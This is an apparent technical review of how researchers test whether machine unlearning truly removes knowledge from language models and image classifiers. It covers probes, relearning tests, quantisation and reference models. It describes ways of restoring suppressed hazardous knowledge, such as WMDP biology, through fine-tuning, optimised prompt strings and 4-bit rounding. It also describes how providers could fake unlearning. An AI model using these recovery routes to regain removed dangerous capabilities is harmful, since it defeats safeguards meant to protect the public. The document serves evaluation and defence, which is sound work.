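The matrix $XX^\top$ lists how similar each pair of inputs is in the first model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied several such measures to Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights. After one unlearning request, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, and brief fine-tuning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers then carried out 100 unlearning requests in a row using gradient ascent. With small steps, accuracy fell from 79% to 17% on the forget set and from 66% to 14% on the retain set. With steps ten times larger, accuracy on both sets fell to zero.

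Measuring how far the internal representations had moved distinguished the recoverable model from the wrecked one before fine-tuning, although both seemed ruined judging by their answers. On the forget set, the average distance was about 10 in the first model and 133 in the second. Fine-tuning on the forget set then raised accuracy on it to 81% in the first model but only 2% in the second.

These comparisons use the original model as the standard, so they show how much a model has changed but not whether it has become more like one that never learned the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares unlearned image classifiers with ten models retrained without one CIFAR-10 category. On images of that category, pairs of retrained models had a CKA of about 0.78 to 0.84. Another retrained model fell within this range, but no model produced by the seven unlearning methods did. The best reached 0.63,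 little better than the original model's 0.58, and four were less similar to the retrained models than the original was.

A large distance from the retrained models doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge remains. A method called Amnesiac scored only 0.09, but three attempts to restore the category by further training on five forgotten images all failed. Unlearning had probably scrambled the model's representations. The paper also treats its test as one-sided, so a result within the retrained range would not count as proof that a model has forgotten.

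### Testing the measurements on known cases

A measurement is easier to trust if it gives the right result on models whose state the researcher already knows. For *Compared to What?* (November 2026), Arsalan Kaleem built such models by inventing 156 people and assigning each a birth city from a list of 12, all with single-token names. The forget set had 48 people, the retain set had 60, and the other 48 were controls that no model learned about. Kaleem used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights in 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has 596 million in 28.

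To create models that had the knowledge, Kaleem fine-tuned each one until it answered correctly for everyone in the forget set. To create a reference model without the knowledge, Kaleem fine-tuned the same base model in the same way but left those people out.

For the suppressed case, Kaleem took a model that knew the facts and applied NPO with a retain term, but froze the lower layers. In one version of Qwen3, only the last of the 28 layers could change. The activity in the frozen layers was identical to what it had been before NPO, so they still held the same information.

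Kaleem compared models only after they had forgotten about equally well without too much damage. Accuracy on the forget set had to be at most 15%, and accuracy on the retain set had to be at least 80% of its earlier value. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 20%. Gradient difference never met these conditions. RMU met them only on Qwen3, after Kaleem raised the limit from 600 to 1,500 steps. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2, but two of its three runs on Qwen3 needed a looser limit on perplexity.

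Each measurement produced a score for every person in the forget set, and Kaleem used AUROC to compare these scores with the reference model's. Each probe scored only people whose prompts were not in its training data, so memorising names could not help. The probe had to learn how the model represented "Paris" for some people and recognise the same pattern for others. For the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forget set, measured how much it improved on the other half, and compared this with the improvement from fine-tuning on people the model had never learned about.

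The models' answers barely separated the suppressed models from the reference model, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 for the training questions and 0.51 to 0.58 for reworded ones. Probes, the logit lens and relearning separated them much better, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 1.00. For two more reference models with different random starts, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 on most measurements, so ordinary variation between training runs does not explain these results.

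Known cases also help reveal mistakes in the testing. In an unpublished earlier version, a bug in how the code numbered word positions made the model that contained all the facts appear to contain only about a third of them. For one prompt, the probability of the right answer was about 2% when the code processed the prompt in a batch and 99.9% when it processed the prompt alone.

### When the measurements disagree

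Kaleem then applied the same measurements to ordinary NPO and RMU. The table shows the AUROC against the reference model for Qwen3. The relearning range for the suppressed models also includes GPT-2.

| Measurement | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

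Kaleem concludes that probes find nothing after NPO or RMU, yet the models relearn the facts much faster than one that never knew them. To compare such different measurements, Kaleem also puts each result on a normalised scale:

$$\text{position}=\frac{d(\text{model})-d(\text{absent})}{d(\text{present})-d(\text{absent})}$$

Here $d$ is the average score on a measurement, so the reference model is at 0 and the model that contains the facts is at 1. For the probe at layer 21, RMU was at 0.00, because the probe's accuracy was 10% on both RMU and the reference model. For relearning, RMU was at 3.2. For example, if relearning had improved the reference model by 2 percentage points and the model that contains the facts by 7, a position of 3.2 would be an improvement of 2 + 3.2 × 5 = 18 points.

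A position above 1 makes some sense, since a model that already knows the facts has little left to relearn. That also makes such a model a poor upper end for the scale, and Kaleem warns that positions become unstable when the present and absent models barely differ.

The disagreement is much weaker for NPO than for RMU. On Qwen3, the AUROC values in the table are almost the same for relearning and the probe, although NPO's positions were 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning and 0.01 to 0.11 for the probe. With 48 people in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so 0.58 to 0.61 is only weak evidence of faster relearning. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one reference model, so how much the result varies between reference models is unknown. The evidence is somewhat better on GPT-2, where relearning scored 0.61 and 0.69 for the two NPO runs.

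For RMU, the reported probes found nothing while the logit lens found a partial trace in the middle layers, though this comes from a single run. The likely reason is that the probes read layers after the ones RMU changed. Kaleem let RMU change only parts of layers 18 to 20, so every earlier layer stayed exactly as it was in the model that knew the facts. This makes the RMU model another suppressed case, for the same reason as the ones Kaleem built deliberately. A developer who probes an unlearned model should therefore include the layers before the change.

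Another measurement failed on the known cases because the distance that activity moves is a poor guide to the information it carries. Under this rule, unlearning was specific if the activity for people in the forget set had moved at least 1.5 times as far as the activity for the controls. Kaleem tested the rule with LEACE, a calculation that erases everything a linear probe could read about the city. LEACE failed at every layer of GPT-2, with ratios of 1.08 to 1.40, but a suppressed version of Qwen3 passed with a ratio of 1.60.

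The experiment used small models and one-token facts, and larger models may store facts learned from ordinary text differently. It shows that probes can find facts hidden by freezing the lower layers, but they may not find facts hidden in other ways.

### Answers that are too unlikely

Over-suppression was the only signal that flagged every unlearned model in Kaleem's study, including those that a probe did not flag. Each unlearned model gave the forgotten answer a much lower probability than the reference model did. Nothing in a reference model's training should make a person's true city less likely than the other cities.

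On Qwen3, the reference model gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats. Guessing evenly among the 12 cities would give about −2.5 nats, so the reference model was usually confident about some other city. The suppressed models averaged about −70 nats. The three NPO runs were 23 to 46 nats below the reference model. RMU was 7.8 nats below it, which makes the right city about 2,400 times less probable than under the reference model. The AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17 for every unlearned model on both Qwen3 and GPT-2.

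Some of this fall was general damage. In the first NPO run on Qwen3, the right answer fell by 37.6 nats for people in the forget set and by 11.4 nats for the controls, so 26.2 nats of the fall were specific to the forget set. For RMU, nearly all of the fall was specific to the forget set.

Once a reference model exists, this test takes little compute because it needs only the probability of the forgotten answer. It detects that someone has trained the model to avoid the answer, but it can't establish that the knowledge remains, because a model could lose a fact and still give the answer an unnaturally low probability. Kaleem did not report results from this test for any unlearned model known to have lost the facts completely, so the experiment can't show whether removing them would also produce such a low probability.

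Kaleem writes that Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found the same gap, but the relevant figure shows a gap in the opposite direction. In models that seemed to have forgotten some invented facts, the loss on reworded versions was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the answers were about 17 times more likely than if the models had never learned the facts. Other results in the paper do support Kaleem, since gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference model's.

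The suppressing neurons that Yang and colleagues describe would produce such low probabilities. To find them, the researchers estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the answer's probability,

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

The value is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against the answer. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, most methods for unlearning facts about celebrities increased the opposing influence more than they reduced the supporting influence.

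They also modified gradient difference to penalize increases in the opposing influence. After fine-tuning on unrelated instructions, the model gave 13% of the forgotten answers, compared with 33% after ordinary gradient difference. This is encouraging, though the estimate of influence is approximate and the penalty uses the same estimate.

### Putting the missing activity back

Researchers can also put the missing activity back and check whether the model responds to it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 unlearning methods in image classification in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took a model already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs, fine-tuned it on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and then made it forget birds. In a second experiment, they used ten ImageNet categories and made the model forget petrol pumps.

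They used a sparse autoencoder to find the activity that represented birds. This is a second network that redescribes a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked 20 features that were active mainly for birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and changed its accuracy on other categories by less than one point, so the features seemed specific to birds.

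They then adjusted each of these features in the unlearned model:

$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the formula would copy the original value. Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$. If a feature had the value 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the formula would set it to 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, far higher than in either model.

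For eight of the 12 methods, restoration at one or more of the three layers tested raised accuracy on the forgotten category above 80% in both experiments. It raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% after random-label training, and from 6% to 100% after SCRUB. One of the eight methods was retraining, which meant fine-tuning the pretrained model on only the other nine categories. The retrained model labelled no birds correctly at first, but restoration raised its accuracy on them to over 99%.

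Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining did not remove all the features learned in the earlier training on ImageNet-21K. This is plausible, and it resembles the Lenovo case, in which a clean installation of Windows left the firmware unchanged. Their conclusion also means that a model retrained from such a checkpoint is not strictly a reference model.

But their test supplies much of the information it is meant to detect, because it takes bird features from the original model, amplifies them and inserts them into the unlearned one. A high score may therefore show only that the later layers respond to a strong bird signal, not that the unlearned model can still produce one. The retrained model scored about as high as the unlearned models that the researchers describe as suppressed, which supports this doubt. Inserting the same features into a model that had not been trained on birds at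 any stage would help to settle the question.

Low scores are ambiguous too. EU-K, a method that resets whole layers, scored 0% after restoration at every layer tested, which Jang and colleagues count as effective deletion. But the reset layers might instead have lost the ability to use the original model's features. If so, the score is weak evidence about what the other layers still contain.

### Checking a provider's claim

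Someone who has asked a company to remove their data may want to know whether the company did anything. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) first showed how a dishonest provider could fake unlearning. To fake forgetting a category, they changed only the classifier's final layer. To fake forgetting individual images, they intercepted those images and returned answers the model had given for similar images outside its training data. Three existing output checks accepted these fakes about 97% of the time.

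Their alternative runs the original and unlearned models on the same images and measures four changes in the internal activity:

| Measure | What it compares for each image |
|---|---|
| Activation route shift | Which units are active, and which are most active |
| Representation shift | The direction of the representation |
| Neighbourhood persistence gap | Which reference images have the most similar representations |
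| Manifold rank drop | How close the image is to others with the same label, relative to what is typical in that model |

For the neighbourhood measure, suppose we list an image's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and six images appear in both lists. The two lists contain 14 different images, so the gap is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.

Any further training can change a model's activity, so Zhou and colleagues also measure an equal number of retained images and subtract their average change. They shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. The verifier accepts the provider's claim if at least two of the four standardised differences exceed a threshold set by the shuffling.

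Across three sets of images and six unlearning methods, the verifier accepted genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time for categories and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected at least 99.5% of the fakes. It also rejected more than 92% of models that had only trained further, had forgotten the wrong images, or had trained more on the images they were supposed to forget. Without the retained images, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for categories and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images in one set of tests.

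The verifier is less reliable at detecting incomplete unlearning. Zhou and colleagues retrained a model after removing only three quarters of the images in a category that should have been removed entirely, and the verifier accepted the result 84% of the time. The method also requires access to the internal activity of both models and relies on the provider submitting the model it actually uses. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so the accuracy figures may not apply to language models.

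"Genuine" here means that the provider ran an unlearning method, not that the method worked. The verifier accepted about 99% of the models that had undergone SCRUB or SalUn to forget a CIFAR-10 category. In a different network, however, Jang and colleagues restored accuracy on birds to 96% or more after each method. The verifier can expose a provider that changed only the outputs, but a provider that honestly used an ineffective method could still pass.

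## What does it show if the capability comes back quickly?

A quick return suggests that unlearning only suppressed the capability, provided that a reference model given the same extra training learns it more slowly. Without that comparison, a quick return shows little, because the extra training may have taught the model the material again.

If the capability comes back quickly, it was probably never fully removed. In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and measures its score on the forgotten material along the way. Similarly, if a program that normally takes ten minutes to download reinstalls in two seconds, its files were probably still on the disk. An installer can log whether it downloaded the files or found them, but training leaves no record of whether a model learned an answer or recovered it.

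The speed of return is also hard to judge on its own. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) pointed out that a tester who measures relearning time has to choose a threshold. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, replace the time in seconds with a sum over the whole learning curve:

$$\text{delay}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big(E_t-E_{\min}\big)$$

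Here $E_t$ is the model's error on the forget set after $t$ training steps, and $E_{\min}$ is the error it would eventually reach. Suppose $E_{\min}$ is 0.1. A model whose error goes 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 has a delay of 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3, while one whose error goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 has a delay of 2.2. The delay uses more of the error curve than a single relearning time does, but a tester still needs to know what delay to expect from a model without the knowledge.

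### When the test teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, ran a relearning test on a model that had never learned the material. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, and wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU. They trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others about different authors. The training should not have helped, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, perhaps because the right answers shared a style that the wrong ones lacked. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

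How much of the capability seems to return also depends on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned the WMDP biology material, accuracy returned to about its original level if they took the most probable letter as the answer. Much less came back if they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have been in the models' ability to pick a letter rather than their knowledge of biology.

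A prompt can supply information too. One common attack searches for a string of tokens that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. An earlier study used a 100-token string to reach about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing that many answers takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. So the string was long enough to contain the answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have found the answers to the rest.

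Their own experiment is better evidence. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that model. When they gave the string to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have transferred answers from the overfitted model, or it may just have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. The fair comparison would be with a string optimised on the ordinary model.

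Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. This is sensible, although nobody yet has a good way to measure that amount. Their critique doesn't show that unlearning worked in the earlier studies. In one case they cite, fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples of other material could hardly have taught the model that much biology.

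### Giving a never-taught model the same training

The most direct control is to give a reference model the same extra training and subtract its improvement from the unlearned model's, as Kaleem did with invented birth cities. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) applies this control to image classifiers without showing the model any forgotten images.

The researchers generated random lists of numbers, rather than using real pictures, and passed them through the classifier's final layer. They kept the labels it gave to the lists it classified most confidently. The lists it classified least confidently probably lay near the boundaries between categories, so the researchers relabelled these as the forgotten category. They then retrained only the final layer on both groups and tested it on real pictures.

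Several unlearning methods failed this test, in that the forgotten category came back while accuracy on the other categories held up. But only some of those methods did worse than a matched model retrained without the category. For the rest, features learned from other pictures were apparently enough to bring the category back, as in Gao and colleagues' probe test. Dehghani and colleagues also make clear that recovery does not prove that a model has memorised its training images.

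### Testing facts that the training cannot teach

Developers of large language models rarely have a reference model to train alongside the unlearned one. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that doesn't need one. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V). Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the answers in V come back, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

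The design follows from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could work out the year from the weights, even with unlimited skill.

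Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their facts included the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions grouped into separate subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. In each case T had 628 facts and V had 157. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with unlearning just strong enough to keep the loss of other knowledge within 5%. To allow for anything that retraining teaches about the format, they gave the original model the same retraining:

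$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on V after retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The rate would be above zero even if the facts were gone, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 60%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 42%, while a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53% after retraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining on some dates still brought back many other dates.

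The results were different for facts added by fine-tuning. The researchers taught the model random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to undo. They tested only one set of facts, but TOFU and many other tests also use material added by fine-tuning, so those tests may overstate how well unlearning works.

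Because the birthdays were invented, the same test could be run on a model that had never seen any of them. After training on T, this model scored at most 31.2% on V, where guessing gives 25%. That is the best score from several training settings, and picking the best tends to exaggerate the result. So training on T taught the model little about V, unlike the training on TOFU questions in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

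Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught the birthdays to the model while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten but was still 82% on those to be kept, so unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83%.

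The test can still miss hidden facts. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T would undo the suppression of T and leave V hidden. The test also works poorly for skills, because a skill such as writing code is hard to divide into pieces that reveal nothing about each other. The same is probably true of many dangerous capabilities.

### Identical answers, different speeds

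For skills, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used small models with known histories. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves exactly like a never-taught one also relearns like one. They ran the experiment twice:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the models | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
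| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Training of the model with both | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens |
| Relearning | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

In each experiment they trained one model with both capabilities and a reference model without the one to be removed. They then trained two "students" to copy the reference model's outputs. One student was the model that already had both capabilities, and the other started from random weights. For each token, the training minimised the divergence

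$$\text{KL}=\sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

which is zero only when the student gives every possible next token $v$ the same probability as the reference model does. The researchers included Korean text and multiplication problems, so the students also had to copy the reference model's failures. The divergence came close to zero for both.

Finally, they trained all three models on the missing capability at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and recorded the best result at each stage. The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the reference model at every learning rate, and multiplication and division also came back quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the reference model.

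The two students had the same structure, almost the same outputs and the same relearning data. They differed mainly in what their weights had contained before they began copying, which is probably why one relearned faster than the other. Both would have passed an output test, at least on text like that used for the copying. Lee and colleagues then based a remedy on the random start.

Another possible explanation is that the student that relearned faster had also had more training overall, which might help a model learn anything new. Testing a third student that had learned and then lost Japanese instead of Korean would show how much of the advantage was specific to Korean. The models are also tiny, and half of one model's original training was in Korean, whereas a dangerous subject would normally make up a very small share.

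*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers a reason for such results. It finds that when researchers fine-tune a model on a narrower range of data, its outputs adapt quickly, but its internal representations drift much more slowly as random changes accumulate. An unlearned model would then be at a stage where its behaviour has changed but most of what produced the old behaviour remains.

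Fast relearning shows that the weights contain something that speeds up relearning. It does not show that the old knowledge is complete, or that a user could access it without training the model. Leftover fragments of Korean grammar might help a model relearn the language faster, even if it could no longer write a Korean sentence. The practical risk also depends on what the training requires. Lee and colleagues used millions of tokens of the forgotten material itself, which an attacker may not have, while Deeb and Roger needed only 628 related facts.

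### Return from loosely related text

A capability can also come back when nobody is trying to restore it. The Knight Capital accident suggested that changes made for other reasons might bring one back, and Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on fairly harmless text can be enough to do so.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. Before unlearning, the model named *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of them. After unlearning, it answered "Tensor Law". The researchers then trained it on questions about a different book by the same author, and it gave *Le Petit Sultan* again, although that title appeared nowhere in the new text. The model could not have guessed an invented title, so it must have kept it in some form.

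In another experiment, a Llama model unlearned the Harry Potter books and was then trained on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. It named her again when asked a question about house-elves. In both experiments, over 70% of relearning attempts succeeded when the unlearning had been light, and fewer did when it had gone further. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of relearning.

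The researchers also tested WMDP, using general paragraphs based on public articles. These did not directly answer the test questions, but they led the unlearned models to give relevant answers to hazardous questions again. Some of this may have been new learning, because background knowledge can help a model work out an answer, so the invented book title is the clearer example.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on the same subject had much less of an advantage in restoring unlearned knowledge than earlier results suggested. When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on every collection of text and took the highest score, most of that advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. An earlier benchmark called BLUR had concluded that closeness of subject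 was the main cause of recovery, but it trained for one pass through each collection, so models given a larger collection received more updates. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery rises and falls during training.

They suspected that the form of the sentences was more important, and measured it by counting the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one text into another:

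$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one change, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75.

Yoon and colleagues then made a Llama model unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give an author's full name from a date and place of birth. They compared further training on two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, and the second contained questions in the same form as the test but about different authors' full names. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. After the model had unlearned the authors through 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the second set restored names within a few steps. Training on the first set restored none, even though that set contained the missing names,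 for instance in questions about where a named author was born.

TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases more than that of the names. Training on similar sentences restored the phrases, and the model then produced the names again. If this explanation is right, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model cannot prevent such recovery just by rejecting data on the forgotten subject.

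Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the training has to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, relearning brought back no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with its average score on the retain set rising from 0.16 to 0.31. However, the relearning questions kept their original form, which made them much less similar to the forget set. Relearning on questions written like the paraphrases would be a harder test. TOFU's wording is also unusually repetitive, so sentence form may matter less for ordinary text.

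### Return after rounding the weights

Knowledge can return without any further training. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits for each weight, and the maximum is taken over a block of weights. Suppose the largest weight in the block is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.34. With 4 bits, the step is 0.1 and both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, and the two values stay different.

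Unlearning methods usually make only small changes to a model's weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding the weights can undo much of the unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. When the methods included measures to protect other knowledge, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that 8-bit rounding can often preserve the changes, because its steps are about 16 times smaller than those of 4-bit rounding.

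Recovery after quantisation is cleaner evidence of suppression than recovery after relearning, because rounding a model's weights cannot teach it what a news article said. The test still needs a control, since rounding can change any model's answers. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also quantised a retrained model, and compared results on four measures of knowledge of the MUSE forget sets. The retrained model's scores changed by between −6 and +3 points. After SimNPO, a variant of NPO, they rose by between 3 and 71 points. After RMU, all four scores fell, so quantisation does not restore knowledge after every unlearning method.

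The control also helps in judging the newer remedies. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, imitate rounding during unlearning, on the weights where it would do most to bring the material back, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. These are their results for gradient ascent with a retain term on the MUSE news articles:

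| Model | Copying forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, full precision | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned with the remedy, 4-bit | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

The remedy worked well when judged against the quantised retrained model in *Fast Unlearning*. That model scored about 20 for copying the news articles and 35 for knowledge of them, since some overlap in wording occurs by chance. With the remedy, the copying score still rises from 0 to 21.1, but the original zero was unnaturally low. Rounding had also restored some of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and the remedy prevented that recovery too.

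Other methods have also done well in this test. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models were somewhat less useful. Since many people quantise the models they download, developers who release weights should test the quantised versions too.

### When the capability comes back slowly

Some recent methods also resist relearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the fact that a model's internal activity varies a lot in a few directions and only a little in most others. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activity in the few dominant directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

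$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If relearning reverses 95% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out when it calculates the loss. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. In the table, MLP Breaking makes the output of certain parts of each layer unlike the original, and CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from each update. Each pair of numbers is accuracy before and after relearning.

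| Method | Computer security | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With the best combination, accuracy ends close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model loses almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU barely helped with computer security and biology, though it cut accuracy on dates after relearning from 64.3% to 54.9%. Xiao and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware training, which is meant to make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights, but it didn't help consistently.

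These results are much better than those Deeb and Roger found in 2024, but they don't show that the knowledge was removed. The theory explains why the changes are hard to reverse, though a model could still hold knowledge that those changes block. Tran and Woo's method raises the same doubt because it adds noise to the weights specifically to delay relearning, and a relearning test is less informative about a method designed to pass it.

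An attacker may also find better training settings than the tester did. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and got the protected model to do as well as the original did after the same kind of training.

If an unlearned model relearns much more slowly than a reference model, something in its weights is probably obstructing the training, and the test cannot show whether the knowledge is still there.

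## Can comparison with a model that never learned the material settle the question?

A reference model is the best available standard, but comparing an unlearned model with it can't fully settle whether the material is gone. Two reference models trained in the same way differ from each other, and an unlearned model can match one of them on familiar questions while still containing the facts. Most developers of large language models also have no reference model, because training one costs about as much as training the original. They rely instead on substitutes, such as facts the model never learned, or on evidence that the provider followed a particular procedure.

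### What a reference model adds and what it costs

An unlearned model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a model could do without the deleted data, a level that *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the deletion floor. Suppose a model's average error on some records rises from 0.10 to 0.60 after unlearning. If a reference model that never saw those records has an error of only 0.15, most of the increase is damage rather than forgetting. The paper recommends reporting all three errors and how far the predictions moved, because a retrained model can predict the deleted records accurately and still give noticeably different predictions.

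A developer may need to train a new reference model for each deletion request. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes such retraining as expensive and often impractical. Developers also have little reason to do it outside research, since they could release a good reference model instead of the unlearned one. Reference models are most useful in small experiments, where they show which cheaper checks are reliable. For larger models, Yoon and colleagues accept the strongest reasonable substitute, provided the developer states what it is and how they trained it.

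A check may find no change even when the provider has deleted the data. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) used exact retraining to test whether an evaluator could tell the requested deletion from the deletion of other data. One of its comparisons found little separation between the original and retrained models.

### Two retrainings give different models

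Two clean installations of the same program put the same files on a disk, apart from details such as dates, but chance makes each training run produce a different model. To measure how much this variation matters, Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference model three times for one model in each of five families and compared the losses, in nats, on reworded facts.

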